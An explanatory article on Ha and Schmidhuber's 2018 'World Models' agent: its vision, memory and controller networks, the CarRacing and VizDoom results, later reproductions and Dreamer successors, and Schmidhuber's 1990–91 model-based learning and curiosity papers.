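# Ha and Schmidhuber's "World Models" (2018) and Schmidhuber's Work of 1990–91

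## How does the 2018 agent work?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next from what it has observed and done so far. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built one for each of two simple video games: CarRacing, a racing game viewed from above, and a scenario from the shooter Doom, run on the research platform VizDoom, in which the player dodges fireballs. In CarRacing, the model supplied useful inputs to a small controller. In VizDoom, the controller trained in the model instead of the game, then played the real game. The split between a model and a controller goes back to papers Schmidhuber wrote in 1990 and 1991, which he cites to claim priority for neural world models.

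### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, observes what happens and sometimes receives a numerical reward. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over a rollout (one complete run from start to end). Model-free methods adjust the policy directly from these rollouts. Model-based methods also learn to predict how the environment responds to actions, and use those predictions to choose actions or train the policy.

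Reward gives an agent little information to learn from. If a car slides off the track, the cause may be the last steering movement or a burst of speed well before it, and the final score is the same either way. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the number of adjustable weights grows. Ha and Schmidhuber say this problem is why model-free networks of the time were small, typically with between a thousand and a million parameters.

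It is much easier to train a large network to predict images than to maximize reward. Every recorded frame supplies thousands of correct values to compare with the network's output, and backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks, can calculate which way to change each weight to reduce the error. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore put nearly all of the agent's parameters into two networks that learn from recorded frames, V (vision) and M (memory). Only the controller, C, which has about a thousand parameters, learns from reward.

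The agent's parts train in stages. First, an agent that acts at random plays 10,000 rollouts, and the program records its actions and the frames. V then trains on the frames, M trains on V's output and the actions, and C trains last. Ha and Schmidhuber say that V and M could in principle train together, but separate training was more practical and needed less tuning. Risi and Stanley (2019), in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, treat separate training as a shortcoming because each part needs its own specialised method.

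Once trained, the agent repeats a loop. V turns the current frame into a latent vector z, a short list of numbers. C takes z and M's running memory, the hidden state h, and outputs an action. The game carries out the action and returns a new frame and a reward. M then uses z and the action to update h for the next step.

### V compresses the frame

V receives each frame as a 64-by-64-pixel image with red, green and blue values for each pixel, 12,288 numbers in all. It reduces these to 32 numbers in CarRacing and 64 in VizDoom.

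V is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder passes the picture through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across it and pick up local patterns. The filters move two pixels at a time, so each layer roughly halves the width and the height. What comes out at the end is a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent number, and V draws z from the corresponding Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution:

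z = μ + σ × ε, where ε is fresh random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The decoder works in the opposite direction and rebuilds a picture from z.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the distance between the original frame and the rebuilt one. The other loss, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the encoder's Gaussians lie from a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Summed over the latent numbers, it is

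KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

The KL term is zero only if every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, in which case z would carry no information about the frame. Reducing one loss therefore tends to increase the other. In *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, Ha and Eck (2017) measured this trade-off in an earlier network of Ha's that draws sketches. When they gave the KL term less weight, reconstructions improved, but the latent numbers were further from the standard Gaussian.

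One reason to accept worse pictures is that M generates its own latent vectors, and some of them will match no frame that V ever encoded. Ha and Schmidhuber say that the KL term makes the world model more robust to these vectors. But too strong a KL term can leave some of the latent numbers carrying no information. To prevent this, flydexo set a floor of 0.5 per latent number on the KL loss in a later reproduction, and all 32 numbers stayed in use (*World Models*, notes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face).

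Training without reward has a drawback here too, because V's losses don't account for which parts of a picture matter for playing. Ha and Schmidhuber report that V reproduced the brick pattern on Doom's side walls in detail, which is irrelevant to dodging fireballs, but failed to reproduce the road tiles in CarRacing, which earn the driver its reward.

### M predicts the next latent vector

A single z describes a still picture, so it does not show how fast the car is moving or where a fireball came from. M supplies this history. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Its hidden state h has 256 numbers in CarRacing and 512 in VizDoom.

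M's task is to model P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ): the probability of each possible next latent vector, given the current action, latent vector and hidden state. For every latent number M outputs five Gaussians, each with a weight π, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The density for one latent number is

p(z) = π₁ N(z; μ₁, σ₁²) + π₂ N(z; μ₂, σ₂²) + … + π₅ N(z; μ₅, σ₅²),

where N is the Gaussian density and the five weights add up to 1. The density of the whole vector is the product of these over all 32 (or 64) latent numbers. A network with this kind of output layer is a mixture density network, hence the abbreviation MDN-RNN for M as a whole.

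A mixture suits events that either happen or don't. Suppose that one latent number is near +1 when a monster has just fired and near −1 when it hasn't, and that monsters fire one time in ten. A network trained to output a single best guess under squared error will learn to output the average, −0.8, which matches neither case. A mixture can place a narrow Gaussian at each of the two values and weight them 0.1 and 0.9. *World Models Implementation In Chainer*, Mufti's independent version of the agent, shows the same effect on a toy curve where one input has three valid outputs. A mixture density network fits the curve, while a plain network misses the pattern.

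However, M's parameter count, worked through below, implies that each latent number has its own five mixture weights, so in a dream the program picks a Gaussian for each number separately. If a fireball shows up in several latent numbers, only the shared hidden state links them, and nothing in a single draw makes them all switch together. The mixture probably still helps, but it doesn't make a single choice between "fires" and "doesn't fire".

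During training, M receives the recorded latent vectors as input, never its own predictions. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the density it assigned to the vector that came next. The program stores μ and σ for each frame and draws a new z from them for every training batch, so that M doesn't overfit to one draw. Since M needs no images, whole CarRacing episodes of 1,000 frames fit on a single graphics processor.

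In VizDoom, M also outputs the probability that the player dies in the next frame. The reward in that game is the number of time steps survived, so a model that predicts death predicts everything the score depends on. This qualifies the idea that the world model learns without reward.

### Temperature

Ha and Schmidhuber use the word "dream" for a simulated environment generated by M. To run a dream, the program draws the next z from M's density and feeds it back in as if V had produced it from a real frame. The temperature τ controls how random the draws are. Following Ha and Eck, the program divides the scores for the five weights by τ before the softmax function turns them into probabilities, and it multiplies each variance σ² by τ. Dividing the scores by τ is equivalent to raising every weight to the power 1/τ and rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

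At τ = 1 the draws follow M's density as it stands. As τ approaches 0 they collapse onto the most likely point. The two changes differ a good deal in size, as the monster with a 10% chance of firing illustrates:

| τ | Chance of drawing the 10% Gaussian | Spread within each Gaussian, relative to τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 3 in 10 billion | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 1.00 |
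| 1.15 | 12.9% | 1.07 |
| 1.3 | 15.6% | 1.14 |

Low temperatures nearly eliminate rare events, while high ones make them somewhat more common and add noise to everything else. Ha and Eck usually kept τ between 0 and 1, but the best VizDoom controller was trained in a dream with τ slightly above 1. Temperature applies only to sampling, not to M's training loss, a detail that flydexo lists among those that separated a naive reproduction from a good one.

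### C chooses the action

C is a single linear layer:

aₜ = W [zₜ hₜ] + b.

The square brackets mean that z and h are joined into one list, W is a table of weights, and b is a short list of constants. In CarRacing the output is three numbers, for steering, accelerator and brake, and a squashing function keeps each in its permitted range. In VizDoom the output is one number between −1 and 1, and that range is divided into thirds for left, stay and right.

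C receives h, from which M computes its predictions, but not M's prediction of the next frame. Ha and Schmidhuber describe h as telling the controller what to expect in the future. That description is a little loose, because in their pseudocode M updates h only after C has acted, so the h that C reads at time t comes from the previous frame and the previous action. M's output layer would turn this h into a prediction of the current frame, which V has already encoded. It couldn't produce the full prediction for the next frame, because that depends on an action C hasn't chosen yet. But h adds information about the past to z, such as speed and direction, which is informative about the future and may be all C needs.

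C learns through CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a search method that uses only the total score of each trial. Mufti describes evolution strategies as guessing and checking on parameters, rather than on actions as in reinforcement learning. CMA-ES keeps a Gaussian distribution over all of C's parameters and draws 64 candidate controllers from it. Each candidate plays 16 rollouts with different random seeds, and its fitness is the average total reward. CMA-ES then moves the centre of the distribution towards the fitter candidates and reshapes it so that the next 64 vary more along directions that have improved fitness.

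Training compares controllers on whole runs, so it doesn't have to work out which action earned the reward, but it needs many runs. One generation takes 1,024 (64 controllers with 16 runs each). In CarRacing, where C trained in the real game, Ha and Schmidhuber reached the required score after 1,800 generations. That is about 1.8 million runs, compared with 10,000 for V and M together, so the world model didn't save time in the game.

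CMA-ES is also the reason C has to be small. The method tracks how every pair of parameters varies together, which takes 376,278 numbers for C's 867 parameters and would take more than 11 trillion for all the parameters of the CarRacing agent. Ha and Schmidhuber chose CMA-ES because it works well up to a few thousand parameters, and C is within that limit.

### Where the parameters are

| Part | CarRacing | VizDoom |
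|---|---|---|
| V | 4,348,547 | 4,446,915 |
| M | 422,368 | 1,678,785 |
| C | 867 | 1,088 |

The CarRacing figure for C is quick to check. Three outputs each need a weight for 32 latent numbers and 256 hidden ones, plus a constant:

3 × (32 + 256) + 3 = 867.

The VizDoom controller has one output and no constant term. Its 1,088 inputs are 64 latent numbers and two 512-number vectors from the LSTM, the hidden state h and the cell state.

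M's count has two parts. An LSTM contains four blocks of weights, here with 256 units each, and every unit reads 35 inputs (32 latent numbers and three action values), the 256 previous hidden values and one constant. The output layer turns 256 hidden values and a constant into 480 numbers, which are a weight, a mean and a standard deviation for each of five Gaussians for each of 32 latent numbers:

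4 × 256 × (35 + 256 + 1) + 257 × 480 = 299,008 + 123,360 = 422,368.

V holds 91% of the CarRacing agent's parameters, M 9% and C about 0.02%. Most of V's parameters are in a single layer. The decoder in *Source code for world_models.vision.VAE.ConvVAE*, from an independent implementation, begins by turning 1,024 channels into 128 with 5 × 5 pixel filters. This takes 5 × 5 × 1,024 × 128 weights and 128 constants, or 3,276,928 parameters, three quarters of V's total.

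The decoder is not used while the agent drives. Its purpose is to train the encoder and let people see what z contains. M's output layer is also unused during real driving, since C reads h directly. The networks that help choose an action (V's encoder, the LSTM and C) have roughly 1.06 million of the agent's 4.77 million parameters. The capacity is in the world model, as Ha and Schmidhuber intended, but a large part of it is used to reconstruct images.

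### Preprint, conference paper, web article and code

Ha and Schmidhuber posted the preprint in March 2018. A shorter version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. It has the same agent and scores but uses more sober language. For example, the preprint's "hallucinated dream" became an environment "generated by its own internal world model".

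Many readers will know *World Models* from its interactive web version, which runs the trained networks in the browser. One demo encodes a Doom screenshot and shows the reconstructed picture beside sliders for several of the latent numbers. The reader can change the scene by moving a slider, or get a new one by randomising z. Another demo places the trained driver in a dream of the racing game. The reader can take over with the arrow keys, steer along a road that M generates frame by frame, and adjust the temperature, τ, with a slider. The Doom dream has the same controls, and turning the temperature down there makes the monsters almost stop firing. The demos used deeplearn.js, a Google library, to run the networks on the reader's own graphics hardware, and p5.js for the drawing.

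Ha released the code in June 2018, written for Google's TensorFlow library, along with trained networks that run on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. To train from scratch, Ha used one graphics processor for V and M and a 64-core machine for C. He estimated that the whole VizDoom experiment takes under 24 hours. CarRacing takes around three days to get close to the published score and possibly weeks to reach it, because all 1,024 rollouts per generation have to run in the actual game.

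## What did the CarRacing and VizDoom experiments show?

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the CarRacing controller in the real game and ran it in a dream generated by M only afterwards, as a demonstration. Only the VizDoom controller learned inside M. The CarRacing experiment therefore tests whether V and M give a controller useful inputs, while the VizDoom experiment tests whether M can replace the game during training.

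### CarRacing

CarRacing generates a new track for every run. The car earns points for each tile of road it reaches and loses 0.1 points per frame. An agent solves the task if it averages at least 900 over 100 consecutive runs, which is hard for people too. Ha could reliably score above 800 by driving very carefully, but struggled to stay above 900.

Ha and Schmidhuber compared three versions of C:

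| What C reads | Parameters in C | Score over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| z | 99 | 632 ± 251 |
| z, through a hidden layer of 40 units | 1,443 | 788 ± 141 |
| z and h | 867 | 906 ± 21 |

The best earlier entry on the public leaderboard scored 838 ± 11. When the controller received only z, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. The version with a hidden layer has more parameters than the full controller but scored well below it, so the gain comes from the information in h rather than from a bigger controller.

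The margin over 900 is thin, and the same controller averaged only 900.46 over 1,024 runs. The lead over methods without a world model also shrank quickly. Risi and Stanley list a 2018 result by Gerber and colleagues, who reached 893 ± 41 with a deep Q-network, a standard model-free method.

Reaching this score also took 1.8 billion frames of the real game, because C trained on 1.8 million runs of 1,000 frames each. Most of these frames went toward the last few points, since according to Ha, 150 to 200 generations are enough for a score of about 880. But even 150 generations take more than 150,000 runs, over 15 times as many as V and M needed.

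### VizDoom

In the VizDoom scenario, Take Cover, a run lasts at most 2,100 time steps (about a minute), and solving the task requires an average survival time above 750 steps.

Because M also predicts death here, it can replace the entire game. A run in the dream ends when M's predicted probability of death exceeds 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber found this cutoff more stable than drawing the outcome at random, because death is unlikely at any single step. As a side effect, a state with a predicted 40% chance of death does not end the run.

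Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers in dreams at five temperatures. They then connected each one to the real game, with V encoding the frames, and measured its average survival over 100 runs:

| τ | Score in the real game | Score in the dream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 193 ± 58 | 2086 ± 140 |
| 0.50 | 196 ± 50 | 2060 ± 277 |
| 1.00 | 868 ± 511 | 1145 ± 690 |
| 1.15 | 1092 ± 556 | 918 ± 546 |
| 1.30 | 753 ± 139 | 732 ± 269 |

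A random player survives for 210 ± 108 steps, and the best leaderboard entry survived for 820 ± 58. The controller trained in the dream at τ = 1.15 survived much longer than either. A controller trained with ordinary sampling, at τ = 1, also passed 750 steps. But the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures survived almost to the limit in the dream and did no better than random play in the game.

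### How the controller exploited the dream

In early experiments, C found tricks that worked in the simulated game but not in the real one. In some runs, it moved in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form, C could make it disappear by moving.

M learned only from random play, so its predictions are most reliable for similar play. A deliberate pattern of movement can lead M into states where its predictions are wrong. CMA-ES ranks controllers only by survival time, and a controller that prevents fireballs survives at least as long as one that dodges them.

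These exploits are easier for C to find because most of its inputs come from M's memory. That memory determines what happens next in the dream, whereas in the real game it only records the past, and changing it doesn't affect the monsters. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state instead of just the screen. C can react directly to the numbers that precede a fireball, and its actions change those numbers.

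Training at τ = 0.1 fails because the monsters don't shoot, whatever C does, so C can survive without learning to dodge.

Raising τ brings the fireballs back and makes their paths less regular. It also disrupts exploits that depend on steering M through a precise series of states. Ha and Schmidhuber chose a probabilistic M partly because they considered the deterministic models in Schmidhuber's 1990–91 papers easy to exploit. But with too much noise, the agent has little to learn from. At higher τ, it sometimes dies in the dream for no visible reason. At τ = 1.30, the controller's real score only just passed 750, but its results were steadier, with a spread of 139 steps instead of 556.

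### How strong is the VizDoom result?

The transfer from dream to game is well supported. Individual runs vary widely, but the mean of 1092 steps over 100 runs has a standard error of only about 56, so it is far above the 750 needed to solve the task.

The evidence for τ = 1.15 is weaker. Ha and Schmidhuber report one score per temperature and do not report how much it would vary if training were repeated. The code Ha released later uses τ = 1.25, and he says its controller should average over 900 steps, so the exact temperature may not matter much.

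Choosing the temperature also required scores from the real game, even though C's training used no real runs beyond the 10,000 random ones used to train V and M. By dream scores alone, τ = 0.10 looks best, and τ = 1.15, which scored highest in the real game, ranks fourth out of five.

The VizDoom experiment also has no baseline, since Ha and Schmidhuber state in their appendix that they never tried to train an agent in the real game. Training in the dream probably saved many real runs, because CMA-ES would have used up 10,000 of them in fewer than ten generations. But without the comparison we don't know how many it saved, or whether a controller trained in the game would have scored above 1092.

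Random play was enough to train M because a player who moves at random still encounters monsters and fireballs, and still dies, but in many games random play never gets past the opening. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop: play with the current controller, record what happens, retrain M on the recordings, retrain C inside M, and repeat. M would also predict rewards and actions, and C could earn a bonus for reaching situations that M predicts badly. They ran only one pass of this loop and left the rest untested. They also doubted that a small LSTM could store everything a longer loop would record, because such networks tend to lose old knowledge as they learn.

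### Re-tests in 2018 and 2019

Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan (2018) first re-tested what h contributes in CarRacing in *Reproducing "World Models"*. They rebuilt the agent and scored 860 ± 120 with a smaller CMA-ES budget. They then left M at its random initial weights, trained C as before, and got 870 ± 120. They argued that C still did well because even a random recurrent network retains information about earlier frames, and therefore about the car's speed.

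This weakens the claim that the car drove well because M learned to predict. Memory seems to account for most of the gain from h. Training M may still matter for the last few points, since neither version reached 906. Tallec and colleagues also noticed that their M mostly failed to capture long-term effects and events with several possible outcomes. Their result doesn't apply to VizDoom, where an untrained M couldn't simulate the game.

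Risi and Stanley trained V, M and C together instead of in separate stages. They used a genetic algorithm, which copies the better agents in a population and adds random changes to their weights. Each of the 200 agents had its own V, M and C, and selection depended only on the driving score. The best agent scored 888 ± 66 after 1,000 generations and 903 ± 72 after 200 more with smaller mutations. That took roughly 320,000 runs, far fewer than the 1.8 million in the original experiment. When Risi and Stanley kept V and M random and evolved only C, the agent failed to learn to drive. Together with Tallec and colleagues' result, this suggests that CarRacing needs a trained V much more than a trained M, although the two teams used different search methods. Risi and Stanley did not try to train a controller inside the evolved M.

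In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) asked whether a world model can emerge without a prediction objective. At each step, their agent saw the real observation with probability p. Otherwise it received the output of its own model network, and it was not told which of the two it had received. They trained the policy and model together purely for reward, so the model improved only if its output helped the policy.

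In Freeman and colleagues' main test, an agent had to swing up a pole attached to a cart and balance it. The agent succeeded when it saw one frame in ten, and about half the time when it saw one in twenty. They then repeated the dream experiment by training new policies entirely inside the resulting models. In the real environment, the best of these policies swung the pole up but balanced it only briefly. The models had learned the difficult swing but little about balancing, which the original agent could do with only an occasional real frame. These models did better than a conventional predictive model of the same size, but not better than one ten times as wide.

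In CarRacing, with V trained as in the 2018 paper, the agent could drive with 70% of the frames missing. Its model predicted small shifts of the car and upcoming bends, but tended not to predict forward motion on straight road. So a model can be wrong about many things and still be useful, as long as it is right where the policy relies on it.

### What successors kept and changed

The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, are the best-known successors. They keep the 2018 agent's encoder and recurrent predictive model, and train the policy on imagined sequences of latent vectors, as in the Doom dream. The main change is the policy's training method. The survey *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) reports that the first Dreamer replaced evolution with gradients computed by backpropagation through the model. Ha and Schmidhuber had suggested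 this option in 2018.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. DreamerV3 uses imagined sequences to train an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates future reward. The actor's gradients come from the Reinforce method, which makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than the critic predicted, and which doesn't need to backpropagate through the model.

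Each imagined sequence in DreamerV3 starts from a recorded moment and lasts 16 steps, and a critic estimates the rewards after that. The Doom dream ran for up to 2,100 steps, which gave errors far more time to build up. DreamerV3's agent also keeps playing as it learns, and the model trains on the new recordings, a loop similar to the one Ha and Schmidhuber left untested. With one set of hyperparameters, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings.

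For Dreamer 4, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap went back to a fixed dataset, training the world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play in Minecraft (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). The policy first learned to imitate that play and then improved inside the model, with no access to the game. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes. It found diamonds in 0.7%, which no agent had done before from recordings alone.

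Several precautions limit the damage from model errors. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation policy it started from, and imagined sequences begin from recorded play. Hafner and colleagues also trained the model's predictions only on an ordinary sample of the recordings, because the extra successful episodes used for imitation could make the model too optimistic. They still describe the model as "far from a full clone of the game", with a short memory and unreliable inventories.

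The newest direct re-test of dream training is less encouraging. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced five agents that learn with world models. They froze each finished model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it, and tested that policy in the real game, as Ha and Schmidhuber had done with VizDoom. Pong scores run from −21 to 21:

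| World model | Original agent | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Lu and colleagues used only one training seed per agent, but the drops are large. They found the same pattern in most of 26 Atari games for the four models they tested there. In Pong, the models made balls vanish or change direction for no reason. When Lu and colleagues added a training loss for the area around the ball, scores rose by 6 to 12 points for four of the five models in a related test. Ha and Schmidhuber's V had a similar weakness with the road tiles.

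Lu and colleagues suggest that the original agents still play well because new recordings keep correcting the model, so it may only need to be accurate near the current policy. To test this, they froze models partway through training and kept training the policies. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no steady trend. So fresh data explains only part of the gap.

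Some robotics researchers build this correction into their methods. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) covers one example, World-VLA-Loop, which feeds a robot policy's new runs back into the model because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that the policy reaches only after it changes.

Exploitation of model errors is still a problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The Doom dream fits this definition because a controller that suppresses fireballs can outscore one that dodges them in the dream, but would score lower in the real game. The paper proves that, for large sets of policies, any model whose ranking differs from the real environment's will reverse at least one pair, unless it rates all the policies equal.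 It also derives a time horizon within which a weaker form of safety holds.

Short horizons seem to help in practice too. *Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a method that plans a few steps ahead and replans at every step. It reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task where a two-link arm must swing itself upright, but warns that models of other environments may be less accurate.

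## What did Schmidhuber's papers of 1990–91 contain, and what did 2018 add?

Schmidhuber's M and C go back to *Making the World Differentiable* (FKI-126-90), a technical report he wrote in Munich in February 1990 and revised that November. *An on-line algorithm for dynamic reinforcement learning and planning in reactive environments*, from June 1990, described an agent that learns a differentiable model of its environment to pursue its only goal, reward. Three small tests followed in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, his paper at that year's NIPS conference. An environment is Markovian for an agent if the current input contains everything the agent needs to choose its best action. Otherwise the agent needs a memory, so Schmidhuber made both networks recurrent.

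### How C learns through M

Improving C by gradient descent requires calculating how a small change in an action would change the reward. A program can calculate this for a neural network but not for the real world, whose equations it doesn't have. Schmidhuber therefore trained M to imitate the world and passed C's gradients back through M.

C receives ordinary observations and the activations of "pain" and "pleasure" units, which report reward. Each of these units has a desired value that never changes. For pain it is zero, as Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, explains. M minimises the squared error of its predictions over all of C's inputs:

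Σₜ Σᵢ (yᵢ(t) − ŷᵢ(t))²,

where yᵢ is the actual value of input i and ŷᵢ is M's prediction. C minimises the distance between the pain and pleasure units, rⱼ, and their desired values, cⱼ:

Σₜ Σⱼ (cⱼ − rⱼ(t))².

Both networks run continually, with no division into episodes. When they learn together, each time step has four parts:

1. C computes an action from its current and earlier inputs.
2. The environment carries out the action and returns new inputs, including any pain or pleasure.
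3. M predicts those inputs from C's last inputs and its action, without seeing the answer.
4. The program adjusts M to predict better and C to bring pain and pleasure closer to their desired values. It then replaces M's predictions with the real inputs, ready for the next step.

The change to one of C's weights, w, is

Δw = α Σⱼ (cⱼ − rⱼ) × ∂r̂ⱼ/∂w,

where α is the learning rate and r̂ⱼ is M's prediction of rⱼ. Suppose a pain unit reads 1 instead of the desired 0, and M's prediction of pain falls by 0.6 per unit increase in w. With α = 0.1, w rises by 0.1 × (0 − 1) × (−0.6) = 0.06, which should mean less pain next time. The pain in this formula is real, and M supplies only the derivative. An inaccurate M can push C in the wrong direction, but it can't make a bad result look good, as the Doom dream could.

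M has to predict the ordinary inputs too, although only pain and pleasure count towards C's goal. An action changes what C observes next, which changes C's later actions and therefore its later pain. Without predictions of the ordinary inputs, the gradient couldn't include this effect.

To follow these paths without storing the past, the program keeps a running derivative of each unit's activation with respect to each weight that affects it, and updates all of these derivatives at every step. This is manageable for a handful of units, but the LSTM in the 2018 CarRacing agent, with 299,008 weights and 256 hidden values, would require about 77 million derivatives per step.

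### Training M first, or both together

The algorithm has two versions. In the sequential version, M first learns from random interactions between C and the environment, then stays fixed while C learns. The 2018 agent is trained in the same order. Schmidhuber considered the sequential version safer, but warned in his NIPS paper that it is bound to fail if the environment changes significantly.

In the parallel version, M and C learn at the same time. M can then adapt to changes and concentrate on the parts of the environment that C encounters. But C may receive wrong gradients while M is inaccurate. Schmidhuber expected this problem to shrink as M improved, and he cited Michael Jordan's observation that C can improve even with an imperfect M. He had no remedy if M got stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to its weights reduces the error.

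M may also forget what it has learned if C moves into an unfamiliar part of the environment, because training on the new part can overwrite the weights that described the old one. Or the two networks can reach a deadlock, in which C repeats an action that looks best according to a flawed M, and M is never trained on the results of the alternatives.

Schmidhuber's answer to these problems was "adaptive randomness". C outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each action, and the program draws the action as

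action = μ + σ × z, where z is random noise.

Gradients can pass through this formula to both μ and σ, so C learns which actions to favor and how much to vary them. In 2018, V draws its latent numbers with a formula of the same form. In 1990, the randomness was in C's actions, while M still predicted a single value for each input.

The exploits in the Doom dream were a harder case of the wrong-model problem because M was frozen, so nothing corrected its errors. When C and M are trained in parallel, C keeps acting in the real environment, so M keeps receiving corrections for whatever C is doing.

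### Planning inside M

M can also replace the environment. M's predictions become C's inputs and C's actions become M's inputs, so the two form one large recurrent network. The program runs this network through a simulated trial and uses gradients to adjust C while keeping M's weights fixed. The NIPS paper refers readers to FKI-126-90 for this kind of look-ahead planning. Schmidhuber's *On Learning to Think* (2015) describes the earlier method as replacing resource-intensive trials in the real world with a series of trials that M simulates using few resources.

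This is the closest counterpart to the Doom dream in the early work. The two differ in their evidence, because Schmidhuber mentions no such simulated trials in his account of the three NIPS experiments.

In 1991, as Ha and Schmidhuber recount, Schmidhuber and Huber trained a network to predict the next image in a sequence. They used it to train a second network that moved a fovea, a small window of sharp vision, across a scene to find a target. The predictive network was feedforward, so it had no memory of earlier images. Like the 2018 agent's V and M, it learned from random behaviour.

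### The NIPS experiments

Two students, Josef Hochreiter (later one of the inventors of the LSTM) and Klaus Bergner, ran the experiments.

In one experiment, C had to behave like a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. Its only feedback was a pain signal whenever it gave a wrong output. C had three units and M had four, and they learned in parallel. Schmidhuber reports that 20 of 30 runs reached an acceptable solution in under a million time steps. Learning is much faster when a teacher supplies the correct outputs, because the system is then given the gradient it otherwise has to discover. A million steps is a lot for one bit of memory, but this is the clearest test of the full algorithm because M was learned and the task required memory.

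Another task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. C received the position of the cart and the angle of the pole but not their velocities, which it had to infer from earlier inputs. Before training, the pole stayed up for about 25 steps on average. Within a few hundred trials, some attempts lasted more than 1,000 steps, and a few with favourable starting positions lasted more than 3,000. The system never learned to balance the pole indefinitely.

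Schmidhuber got the best of these results by replacing M with a "perfect" model, the known equations of the cart and pole. These best results therefore show that a recurrent controller can learn from gradients passed through a model, but not that a learned M was good enough to supply those gradients.

The remaining experiment gave C the velocities and added a critic, which estimates future pain. Schmidhuber changed the target for M's pain outputs from the next pain signal to

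r(t+1) + γ r̂(t+1),

the next pain plus M's own estimate of the pain after that, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Earlier critics produced one number. This one had four outputs, for hitting either end of the track and for the pole falling either way. In each of five runs, the system needed no more than 750 failures before its first attempt of over 30,000 steps. In an earlier system by Charles Anderson, the longest attempt lasted about 29,000 steps and came after more than 7,000 failures. The improvement is large, though five runs are few and the task no longer required memory.

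### A re-implementation in 2026

An open-source project, cybertronai's *pole-balance-non-markov* (2026), repeats the pole task without velocities and with a learned M. Its M has 32 hidden units and its C has 16. C trains on 50-step sequences simulated by M, so the project also tests learning inside M. With one random seed, C balanced the real pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 30 test episodes, after about nine seconds of training on a laptop.

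That seed was lucky. At the default settings, only one of ten seeds produced at least one 1,000-step episode, although seven averaged at least 100 steps. Some of the others succeeded after further rounds of training.

The re-implementation also departs from the 1990 procedure in ways that make the task easier. C is penalised at every step for letting the pole lean, whereas the original system received a pain signal only at failure. After each round of training, M learns from new runs by the current C. cybertronai found that without these updates, balancing stalled at about 150 steps however long C trained, because C moved into states that random behaviour had rarely reached. M's simulated positions also drifted from the real ones within a few hundred milliseconds. Learning through a learned M can therefore work on this task, but it took more than the single pass that was enough in VizDoom.

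### Curiosity and boredom

Random behaviour is a slow way to gather training data for M, so Schmidhuber proposed giving C extra reward whenever M's predictions were wrong. C would then seek out situations that M predicted badly. As M learned to predict them, the reward would fall and C would get "bored" and move on.

In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) turned the principle into a system by giving M one additional output, which learned to predict M's error. C learned to choose actions that would activate this output. In a later review of the field, Schmidhuber (2010) dates the first implementation to 1990.

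The weakness of this scheme is noise. If M has to predict the toss of a fair coin, coded as 0 or 1, its best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. M can never improve on that, so C could collect the reward forever by watching the coin.

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) fixed the problem by rewarding C for reductions in M's error instead of for the error itself. A separate confidence network estimates how large M's error will be in a given situation. C's reward is the estimate before learning from an event minus the estimate afterwards. Once M has settled on predicting 0.5 for the coin, the difference is zero on average, so C earns no average reward by staying.

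In a test with 100 states, some of the environment's reactions were random and others followed fixed rules. M's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster with this reward than with random exploration. That figure gives only the maximum gain, and the details are in a technical report that is hard to obtain. The developers of cybertronai's *curiosity-three-regions* couldn't retrieve the full report, so they reconstructed the experiment from the conference abstract and Schmidhuber's later reviews.

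### *On Learning to Think*

By 2015, Schmidhuber saw several limits in his early systems. They lacked powerful recurrent networks such as the LSTM. In noisy environments, the world model M learned to predict only the average outcome. Planning meant simulating every possible future one step at a time, whereas people skip details that don't matter.

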